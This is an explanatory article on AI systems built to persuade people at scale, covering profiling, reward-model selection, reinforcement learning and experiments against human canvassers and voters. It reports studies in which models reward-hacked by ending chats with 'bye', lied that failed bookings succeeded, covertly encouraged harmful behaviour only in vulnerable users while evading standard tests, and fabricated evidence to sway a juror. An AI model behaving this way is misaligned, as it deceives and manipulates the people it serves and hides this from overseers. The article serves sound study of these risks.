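# Automated persuasion at scale: should adaptive, personalised influence systems be put into operation?

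## What is automated persuasion at scale, and how does it differ from generating messages?

Automated persuasion at scale is the use of AI systems to change what large numbers of people believe or do, with software instead of a person choosing the words for each recipient. Campaigns, advertisers and health services have long had to trade reach against personal attention. A leaflet reaches millions cheaply but gives everyone the same message, while a canvasser or nurse can answer each person's doubts but only so many times a day. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, loosen that trade-off because one model can hold a different conversation with each of a million people. The operator, the person or organisation that deploys the system and sets its goal, can also record which conversations worked and change the system accordingly.

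### Kinds of influence

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them, short of force. The person the operator is trying to influence is the target. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, points out that some writers use the word only for honest argument. The broad sense is more practical because a person or model told to change someone's opinion will probably mix fair and unfair means, and researchers need a word that covers both.

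El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish two forms of persuasion in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the target can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias in human judgement or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, but other kinds of manipulation, such as a guilt trip, can work without any false statement. Philosophers still disagree about where manipulation begins.

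Coercion restricts a person's choice, typically by a threat. A nudge, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, changes how a choice appears while leaving every option open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate instead of the equally true 10 per cent fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients agree to the operation more readily when they hear the survival rate. It is still debated whether the surgeon has manipulated the patient.

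In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separately measure two kinds of harm from influence. Process harm is the wrong in how someone influences a person, and outcome harm is the damage from what that person then believes or does. A manipulative sales pitch that fails causes process harm but no outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine the reverse, in which someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They also describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Most real conversations mix rational and manipulative influence in this way, so it is hard to classify whole systems as one or the other.

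### One request, four steps

Suppose a health service wants people to book a flu vaccination. At step one, generic message generation, a model writes one text telling everybody that flu season is starting and that they can book a free vaccine at their pharmacy. Such texts can work. In autumn 2020, researchers tried 22 text messages designed by behavioural scientists on nearly 700,000 Walmart Pharmacy patients in the United States. *A guide to megastudies* reports that every message produced more vaccinations than sending nothing. A language model could do the same work at lower cost, drafting thousands more messages in an hour.

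In step two, the sender adjusts the message once to match a profile, the stored or inferred facts about the target. This is called personalisation. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* distinguishes targeting, which addresses a subgroup with shared characteristics, from tailoring, which addresses one individual. People with asthma might all get a paragraph about asthma, while a particular 70-year-old who missed last year's vaccination might get a letter that mentions this and names a clinic two streets away. But if the sender has guessed wrongly why that person stayed away, the letter gives the sender no way to find out.

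At step three the target can reply. If they write that last year's injection made them ill, the chatbot explains that a sore arm and a mild fever are common and that the injected vaccine cannot cause flu. If they write that they work during the day, it offers an evening appointment. The chatbot needs no stored profile for this, because the target supplies the relevant facts. Chatbots appeal to health services because of their cost. *Chatbot-Delivered Online Intervention to Promote Seasonal Influenza Vaccination During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that posted reminders had small effects in earlier trials, while telephone sessions and home visits had larger effects but took far more staff time. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* cites a Hong Kong chatbot trial among people aged 65 or over, in which 50.5 per cent of the chatbot group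 got vaccinated, against 35.5 per cent of the control group.

Step four is an adaptive influence system. It profiles individuals and adjusts during the conversation, and its operator has optimised it for an effect on them. The flu system now records that this target has missed two appointments and replies mostly in the evening. When the replies become curt, it stops citing statistics and mentions the grandchildren. It then logs whether the target makes a booking. After a few hundred thousand conversations, the logs show that mentioning grandchildren works well on people over 70, so the system does it more often. Nobody at the health service has to think of that appeal or approve it. Success is measured by bookings, so a booking made out of fright counts the same as one prompted by a clear explanation.

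Researchers have built the parts of such a system under controlled conditions. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, sent daily texts to people with diabetes and used electronic pill bottles to record whether they took their medicine. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward, adjusted five features of the texts according to what had worked on each patient. These features included positive or negative framing and references to loved ones. The system had a profile of each patient and a feedback loop, but it did not hold conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a language model that also conversed with participants. At each turn it produced at least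 12 candidate replies, and a reward model, a second model trained to predict how well a reply will achieve the goal, picked the one to send. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), an AI persuader adapted to participants' physiological signals without telling them.

El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons for treating conversational systems as a new kind of risk. The system can adjust a manipulative strategy after each reply. Over a long exchange, it can influence someone in steps too small to notice. And there are too many conversations for people to review.

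### How researchers measure an effect

Half of the people who used the Hong Kong chatbot got vaccinated, but so did more than a third of those who did not. Persuasion experiments therefore need a control group, and researchers assign people to groups at random so that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in the treatment. The effect is the difference in outcomes between the groups, which here is 15 percentage points.

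Researchers usually measure opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues asked UK adults how far they agreed with political statements before and after a conversation with a model, then compared their average final answer with that of people who had had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments covered 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points on average. These points measure how far agreement shifted, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and coming out lukewarm about it.

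Relative figures sound larger than absolute ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, depending on the model, but the absolute gain was 2.94 to 3.60 points. The control group also affects what a result means. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control participants read information cards that also leaned to one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading. In the diabetes trial, the control patients got no messages, so the design cannot separate the benefit of the learning program from the benefit of getting any reminder. The patients who got texts took their medicine more reliably, by 13.6 percentage points after adjustment, but with only 60 patients in the trial, the plausible range ran from 1.7 to 27.1.

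To compare results on different scales, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* cites a pooled analysis of 32 studies of computer-tailored help for smokers, with an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Statisticians call an effect of that size small, but in these studies it meant six more people in every hundred quitting, with 20 per cent of the tailored group having quit at the end, against 14 per cent of the comparison group. The two figures describe the same gap because the standard deviation for a yes-or-no outcome averaging 17 per cent is √(0.17 × 0.83), or about 0.38, and 0.06 divided by 0.38 is 0.16.

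What people say after a conversation is weaker evidence of persuasion than what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* describes charity experiments in which an agent's emotional language and apparent personality changed trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore counted signatures on real petitions, and found that conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in another. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. Simon's main reservation is that researchers pay people to sit down with a chatbot, whereas a real campaign must get them to start the conversation and stay in it.

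### When a system is operational

An adaptive influence system is operational when it is used on real targets to pursue an operator's goal and the results are used to improve it. The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues were not operational in this sense. An ethics committee supervised them, and participants had to watch a debriefing video and pass a quiz on it before they left. A capability that nobody uses is not operational either. Almost any current chatbot could argue for a vaccine or a candidate, but it has no targets until someone uses it for that purpose.

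Some cases fall between research and operational use. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics of language-model agents that took part covertly in a field experiment, since discontinued. Although researchers ran the experiment, the people the agents engaged did not know what they were dealing with, and the influence on them was as real as any campaign's. The paper's analysis treats undisclosed deployment as a distinct governance problem because it blurs the boundary between ordinary speech among people and engineered influence. An operator can also use stealth persuasion, which hides persuasion in a conversation that the target believes has another purpose. For example, someone might ask an assistant for a recipe and also get a case for a particular brand.

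Whether to operate such a system is a separate question from whether the underlying model should exist, since the same model can translate a vaccination leaflet or run a pressure campaign. Much of a model's persuasive power also comes from choices people make after the basic model is finished. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to pack their replies with information raised the average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. Adding a reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of the far larger GPT-4o. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes how an operator could steer a model's replies while it runs, and steer more strongly for users who seem receptive, without altering the model itself. This design is feasible, though no product is known to use it, and inspecting the model would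 not reveal it.

Developers also affect how persuasive a model is. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart in a direct comparison. Still, a rule that covered only the largest models would miss the small model with the reward model attached.

### Leaflets, voter files and language models

Health educators were the first to study personalisation systematically. An early paper, *One size does not fit all*, argued that new technology had made it practical to collect information from individuals and send each person material tailored to it. Tailoring had a real but modest effect. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials with 58,454 participants and found an average correlation of 0.074 between tailoring and changes in health behaviour, equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.15 standard deviations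 between two groups of equal size.

Political campaigns made larger promises. *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018), submitted to a US Senate committee by the political scientist, quotes press reports from 2004, 2008 and 2012 that each wrongly announced that campaigns could now read individual voters' minds. The most useful facts were in public records, such as age and party registration, and commercial data added little. For example, boat owners lean Republican, but a campaign that already knows a voter's age, race and wealthy seaside address can predict that leaning without knowing about the boat. Such data helped campaigns mobilise supporters, but persuading opponents was much harder, partly because the secret ballot kept campaigns from learning whose vote they had changed. In terms of the four steps, campaigns were stuck at step two because they lacked feedback.

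Cambridge Analytica, a British-run consultancy that worked on Republican campaigns in the United States, claimed to have gone further. It bought data that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had gathered through a Facebook personality quiz, which also collected information on the quiz-takers' friends. The company used this data to predict personality traits for about 30 million US voters. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reviewed 700 terabytes of the company's material. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the company mostly used standard methods from freely available software, that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the original data, and that its own staff had doubts. The ICO could not determine whether any campaign had used particular parts of Kogan's data.

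Hersh knew of no experimental evidence that the targeting had worked, and had reasons to think it had not. Campaign models of even a stable trait like racial identity were wrong 25 to 30 per cent of the time, personality is harder to predict, and voters in Hersh's own experiments punished candidates whose messages were clearly meant for someone else. Hersh also told the senators that this scepticism was highly uncertain and that other firms would try harder.

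Language models let campaigns converse with many people at little cost. A campaign no longer has to infer a voter's worries from Facebook "likes" if the voter will type them out. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a UK firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The AI got people to give 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity. The older approach of fitting the message to a profile has had weaker results. Some experiments find that it helps, but across the methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried, it added 0.43 points on average.

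## How does an adaptive influence system work?

An adaptive influence system runs in a loop. It builds a profile of the target, detects signs of mood and resistance, chooses an approach, drafts several replies, scores them, sends one and records what happens. The operator then uses the records to change how the system chooses next time. Most published designs cover only one or two of these stages, and many researchers have tested theirs on simulated targets instead of people.

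### Building the profile

A profile can start from records the operator already holds, such as missed appointments, or from what the target has typed. Ordinary chatbots already keep this kind of material. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) describes a ChatGPT memory feature that stores a summary of each user, with headings for preferred styles of response, past topics and "helpful user insights". An operator with something to promote could use the same summary to choose what to say to that user.

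A model can try to infer what the records lack. Psychologists commonly describe personality by the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* recounts how researchers used to predict these traits with programs trained on Facebook Likes, status updates and browsing histories matched to questionnaires. A large language model can do it without special training. Earlier studies collected in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between traits inferred from people's writing and their questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot reached an average correlation of 0.44 when the researchers told it to draw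 out relevant information, so asking questions probably helps.

These correlations are useful to an operator with many targets but unreliable for judging any one person. If a trait follows a bell curve, a prediction that has a correlation of 0.40 with it puts someone on the correct side of the average about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, used seven commercial AI models to score personality from people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with participants' self-ratings at least as well as ratings by other people typically do, and they helped predict participants' daily behaviour and mental health. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* notes that the study did not test whether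 accuracy varies by age, gender or race.

Chat logs are closer to what an operator would have. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained a classifier on 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations collected from 668 people. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the classifier was up to 60 per cent accurate. That is a small gain over guessing if there are two equally common categories, and a large one if there are five.

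Plain facts about a person may be more useful to a persuader than trait scores. In the most extreme case reported in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a single conversation was enough to infer 15 of 21 personal attributes correctly, including social, economic and clinical ones.

Which facts about a person help to persuade them depends on the topic. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any comment that changes their mind. These posters had each written an average of 784 earlier posts and comments, too many to use in full, so one model writes a query suited to the topic, such as whether someone discussing healthcare puts individual autonomy above collective benefit. A search finds matching posts and comments,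 and a second model summarises them. During training, the researchers favoured summaries that helped a third model predict which comments would change the poster's mind.

When Llama 3.3 70B made the predictions, the F1 score, which balances missed changes of mind against false alarms, rose from 33 to 47 per cent. The model's chance of ranking a successful comment above an unsuccessful one rose only from 65 to 68 per cent. Even with a profile built for this purpose, most of the uncertainty about which comments would succeed remained.

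### Reading resistance and choosing an approach

During the conversation, a curt answer or a change of subject can show that an argument is failing. Pauses and tone can also show this on a voice call, and sensors can pick up signals the target never chose to send, as in the experiment in *Sensed but Not Told*.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of resistance. Someone may hold an entrenched belief, feel that agreeing would threaten their identity, resent being pushed (reactance) or be torn between views. Each calls for a different approach. A patient who is torn might welcome more statistics about flu, but the same statistics might make one who resents pressure more resistant. The paper's system gets feedback after every turn from a measure of how far a simulated target's belief has moved, so it can learn which remarks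 helped before the conversation ends.

Han, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Ψ-Bench*, trained a small model to infer a profile of the client from the conversation so far and pass it to the persuader. When a simulated client in one debate complained that a protest blocked traffic and bothered friends, the persuader dropped its abstract principles and argued from the protest's practical effects. Inferred profiles raised persuasion scores by 9 per cent on average and true profiles by 18 per cent, while a profile of the wrong person had little effect. Another AI model gave these scores, and the comparison with human clients involved only five people and 50 conversations. Personalisation has increased persuasion much less in experiments on real people.

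A system can also learn which approach to use. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a charity persuader that re-estimates the target's personality at each turn. Its reward rises if the target agrees to donate and with the amount, and falls if the target later changes their mind. In simulation, the version with both the personality estimates and this penalty collected the most in donations. However, the model that predicted agreement had no detectable predictive power, so part of the reward was close to noise.

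### Scoring the candidate replies

Write p for the profile, h for the conversation so far and a for a candidate reply. R is the reward, a number that the operator attaches to the result, such as 1 for a booking and 0 for no booking. The rule for choosing a reply is then:

send the a that maximises E(R | p, h, a)

E stands for the expected value, the average result over many cases with the same profile, conversation and reply. If the only reward is 1 for a booking, the expected reward is the probability of a booking. If the operator also subtracts 3 for a complaint, a reply with a 30 per cent chance of a booking and a 5 per cent chance of a complaint has an expected reward of 0.30 − (3 × 0.05) = 0.15.

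Nobody knows these probabilities, so a reward model estimates them. Hackenburg and colleagues built their reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict the change in belief from the dialogue so far. They used it to choose from a fixed number of drafts (12 or 20) at each turn, a method called best-of-n selection. This method doesn't change the model that writes the drafts, so the researchers could also apply it to closed commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

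Generating more drafts soon brings diminishing returns. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is typically about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. An imperfect reward model achieves only part of that gain, and the gain is small if the drafts are nearly alike. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that similarity between drafts is one reason selection helped the commercial models less than the open ones. Their reward model also chose only among drafts that followed the same randomly assigned strategy, such as storytelling or arguing from facts, so a system that could switch strategies might gain more.

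Selection also has a built-in weakness. The top-scoring draft out of 20 is often one that the reward model has overrated, and this becomes more likely as the number of drafts grows.

### When the highest-scoring reply is false

This example returns to the flu chatbot and uses invented numbers. The target has just written that last year's injection made them ill. The system drafts three replies, and the only reward it can earn is 1 point for a booking. The last two columns show the scores if the operator also subtracts 0.2 whenever an automatic checker flags a false claim.

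| Reply | Chance of a booking | Score if the checker catches 90% of false claims | Score if it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a sore arm and mild fever are common, and the injected vaccine cannot cause flu | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| B: the same explanation, with an evening appointment | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| C: this year's vaccine has no side effects (false) | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Without the penalty, the system sends C. Over 10,000 such conversations, it gets 900 more bookings than B would have, and tells 10,000 people something false. The loss of trust when their arms start to ache does not affect the system's choice, because the operator left it out of the reward. With the penalty, B earns a higher reward than C if the checker is good, but C stays slightly ahead if the checker is poor. At this penalty, the checker has to catch more than 45 per cent of the false claims for the honest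 message to earn the higher reward.

The effect was milder with real participants. When Hackenburg and colleagues added reward-model selection to the open models, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The false claims were probably not what persuaded people. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information did not make it significantly more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The evidence leans towards false claims being a by-product of packing in more information, but a reward that ignores accuracy does not penalise them.

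### Learning from the results

After the reply is sent, the system records what the target does, and the operator can adjust future choices. In an ordinary A/B test, half of the people get each version until the test ends. Bandit testing, named after slot machines, sends more people the version that is doing better as results come in. A simple bandit sends the leading message to nine people in ten and picks a message at random for the tenth, in case the early lead was due to chance. A contextual bandit keeps separate tallies for different kinds of target, so the flu system could learn to mention grandchildren to people over 70 and offer evening appointments to people with jobs.

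Live tests of this sort are older than today's chatbots. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) used the scores that Amazon Alexa users gave their conversations to compare six methods of choosing replies. The highest-scoring method used a policy learned in a simulation.

Reinforcement learning goes further than selection because it changes the drafting model. The model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely in future. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave on a message. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million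 prompts for each version, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28 per cent more of them, a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

This version was also more cheerful, and its helpfulness score was 16 per cent lower. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the model began to end conversations for no reason, sometimes telling users "bye" turn after turn. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score in a way its designers did not want. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which companion apps offer. Meta was training the model to win approval, not to change beliefs, but an operator could train a model on bookings or donations instead of hearts.

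Researchers have not settled which kind of training makes a model most persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, showed 835 Americans texts on ten political issues. They first trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on conspiracy websites, because it still refused some requests to be more persuasive. Further training on examples of persuasive argument increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations (SD). The last stage, preference optimisation, trained the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments and added only 0.03 SD.

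Dalmiere and colleagues present this as consistent with the earlier 76,977-person study, but the two disagree on this point. In the earlier study, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain from training on persuasive examples but a clear gain from using a reward model. The methods differ, since a reward model picks among new drafts during a live conversation, while Dalmiere and colleagues used fixed texts and took the training data for both stages from the same collection. With about 175 people in each group, their result is also compatible with a benefit from preference optimisation of up to roughly 0.24 SD. Their GPT-4 texts did no better than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with most other experiments and suggests caution about the whole set-up.

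### Why scale matters

Small improvements are hard to see because people differ so much from one another. Suppose an operator wants to know whether personalisation really adds the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and final opinions have an SD of 25 points on the 100-point scale. The number of people needed in each arm of the test is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 0.43² ≈ 53,000

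The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The test has two arms, so it needs about 106,000 conversations in total. The professional canvassers who competed against AI had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers, less than a tenth of that total. A platform with a million conversations a day could finish the test in under three hours.

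The number of people required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. A 3-point improvement needs only about 1,100 people per arm, which a large canvassing operation could manage. Measuring opinions beforehand also reduces the number. If opinions before and after correlate at 0.8, the 53,000 falls to about 19,000. Scale therefore helps most with small refinements, which an operator can keep testing and combining, although nobody has shown that such gains accumulate.

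Detecting changes in rare outcomes also takes large samples. In Meta's test, the more cautious version got 9.7 per cent more hearts, a difference only just distinguishable from chance even with a million prompts per arm. Scale also lets a system learn about small groups. An operator needs roughly 110,000 conversations in total to detect a 3-point difference among the 2 per cent of users who share some vulnerability. But even with a large sample, an operator cannot learn from outcomes it never observes, such as votes in a secret ballot.

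### Manipulation learned from feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A vulnerable minority of the simulated users of a therapy chatbot approved when it endorsed their drug use or stealing, and within a few rounds of training it did so. A travel assistant learned to tell customers that their booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed.

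The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving the other 98 per cent proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. As another remedy, they tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The travel assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk customers out of travelling, which is harder to spot.

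These experiments had no real users, and most of the conversations lasted one or two turns. Williams and colleagues reply, plausibly, that the same result would occur if only a few real people rewarded harmful answers. The closest evidence from real users comes from Meta, where the model visibly exploited its reward by saying goodbye too often. But Meta also rewarded safety and helpfulness, and its researchers admit that they could have missed subtler changes by reading only samples of replies.

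In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to persuade by directly rewarding it for changing a listener's belief. They used historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a small model as prosecutor and a larger one as juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything it made up. The reward was the juror's final belief in guilt minus the initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a stubborn juror whose initial belief in guilt was 10 per cent, 100 steps of training raised the prosecutor's average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained model also invented claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks it had not been trained on.

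The tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts included false information, misrepresentation and pressure to change one's belief, but also some fair ones, such as appeals to logic. The reward did not distinguish between fair and unfair tactics. Some of the fabrications were not deliberate, since the trained models had also become worse at recognising them. The juror was also a model, which may be easier to fool than a person. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage for made-up information among real participants.

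Telling the prosecutor which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded with training. In its written reasoning, the prosecutor sometimes listed a tactic as forbidden just before using it. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic cut their use by more than half, but also made training less effective: the smaller model's belief shift grew by 27 per cent instead of about 75 per cent. Starting from clean examples written by a stronger model gave a better balance between reducing forbidden tactics and increasing belief shift. Training the prosecutor to detect fabrications made it almost perfect at detecting them, but it still used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

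## How persuasive is AI in conversation, compared with people and advertisements?

An AI that persuades a simulated juror may still fail to persuade people. The fullest test on people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a set of four experiments that researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data. Across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 targets, AI was more persuasive than every class of human persuader tested.

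### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

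The random laypeople on the human side were online survey workers. For a second group, the researchers invited roughly the best tenth of 1,154 such workers who had competed in a three-week knockout tournament of 9,475 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also voted on which policies everyone would argue for, so the topics suited them. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm.

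| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 bonus per conversation, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
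| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, the same prizes, topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI shifted opinion by about 13 points. It led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among targets who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the different human groups.

Because an average can hide a few exceptional persuaders, the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two studies. The best person scored 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average in those studies. The estimation method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, so it might understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone had equalled the AI.

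The design handicapped people in one way. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of people's messages, and people could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers would be faster, and speed mattered a great deal.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

For the second study, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. For each of their earlier conversations, they could also see how far it had shifted the target and what the AI would have written at any point in it.

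After coaching, they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI had outperformed debaters by 6.0 points in the first study alone (the 4.6 in the table pools three studies), and it outperformed the coached group by 4.1 points.

The researchers also tested the AI at human speed. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI had sent 294 words in under a second. The slowed AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to +1.6, even though it kept people talking for more turns and so wrote roughly a quarter more words per conversation. Word for word, the AI was probably no better at arguing than a coached champion, but an operator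 has no reason to slow its own system down.

The slowed AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the researchers think this is why it lost its lead. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Targets were poor judges of accuracy. Their feeling that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

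This explanation fits the data well, but the experiment cannot isolate it, because the limit changed length, speed and number of claims together. It also cannot show why more claims would help. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

### Small sums for charity

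The fourth study measured donations instead of opinions. Each target had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something (by 6.0 percentage points), and those who gave also gave more.

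These sums are tiny, and participants gave them from a bonus they had received minutes before. The firm's earlier campaigns brought in about £36.50 per donor, presumably from the donors' own money. The study is good evidence that AI can prompt a small donation on the spot, but it doesn't show whether AI would win more monthly direct debits than a canvasser would. When the researchers offered a fresh £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

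Most of the change in opinion wore off too. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 targets from the first three studies, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it counts against the suspicion that people in such experiments only say what they think the researchers want to hear.

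### Voters in three elections

Preferences between candidates may be harder to shift than opinions on a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates in a national election. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

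| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups afterwards (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 (Harris or Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada, 2025 (Carney or Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland, 2025 (Trzaskowski or Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

These gaps compare people who heard opposite arguments, so if both chatbots were equally effective, each moved its listeners by about half the gap. The Canadian results for stated votes are consistent with this. Among people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points, while the gap between the two groups was 8.4 points.

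Voters who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than supporters, who had less room to move. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of about 10 points among these opposing voters in Canada and Poland. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Harris on the basis of her policies moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and its pro-Trump counterpart moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points.

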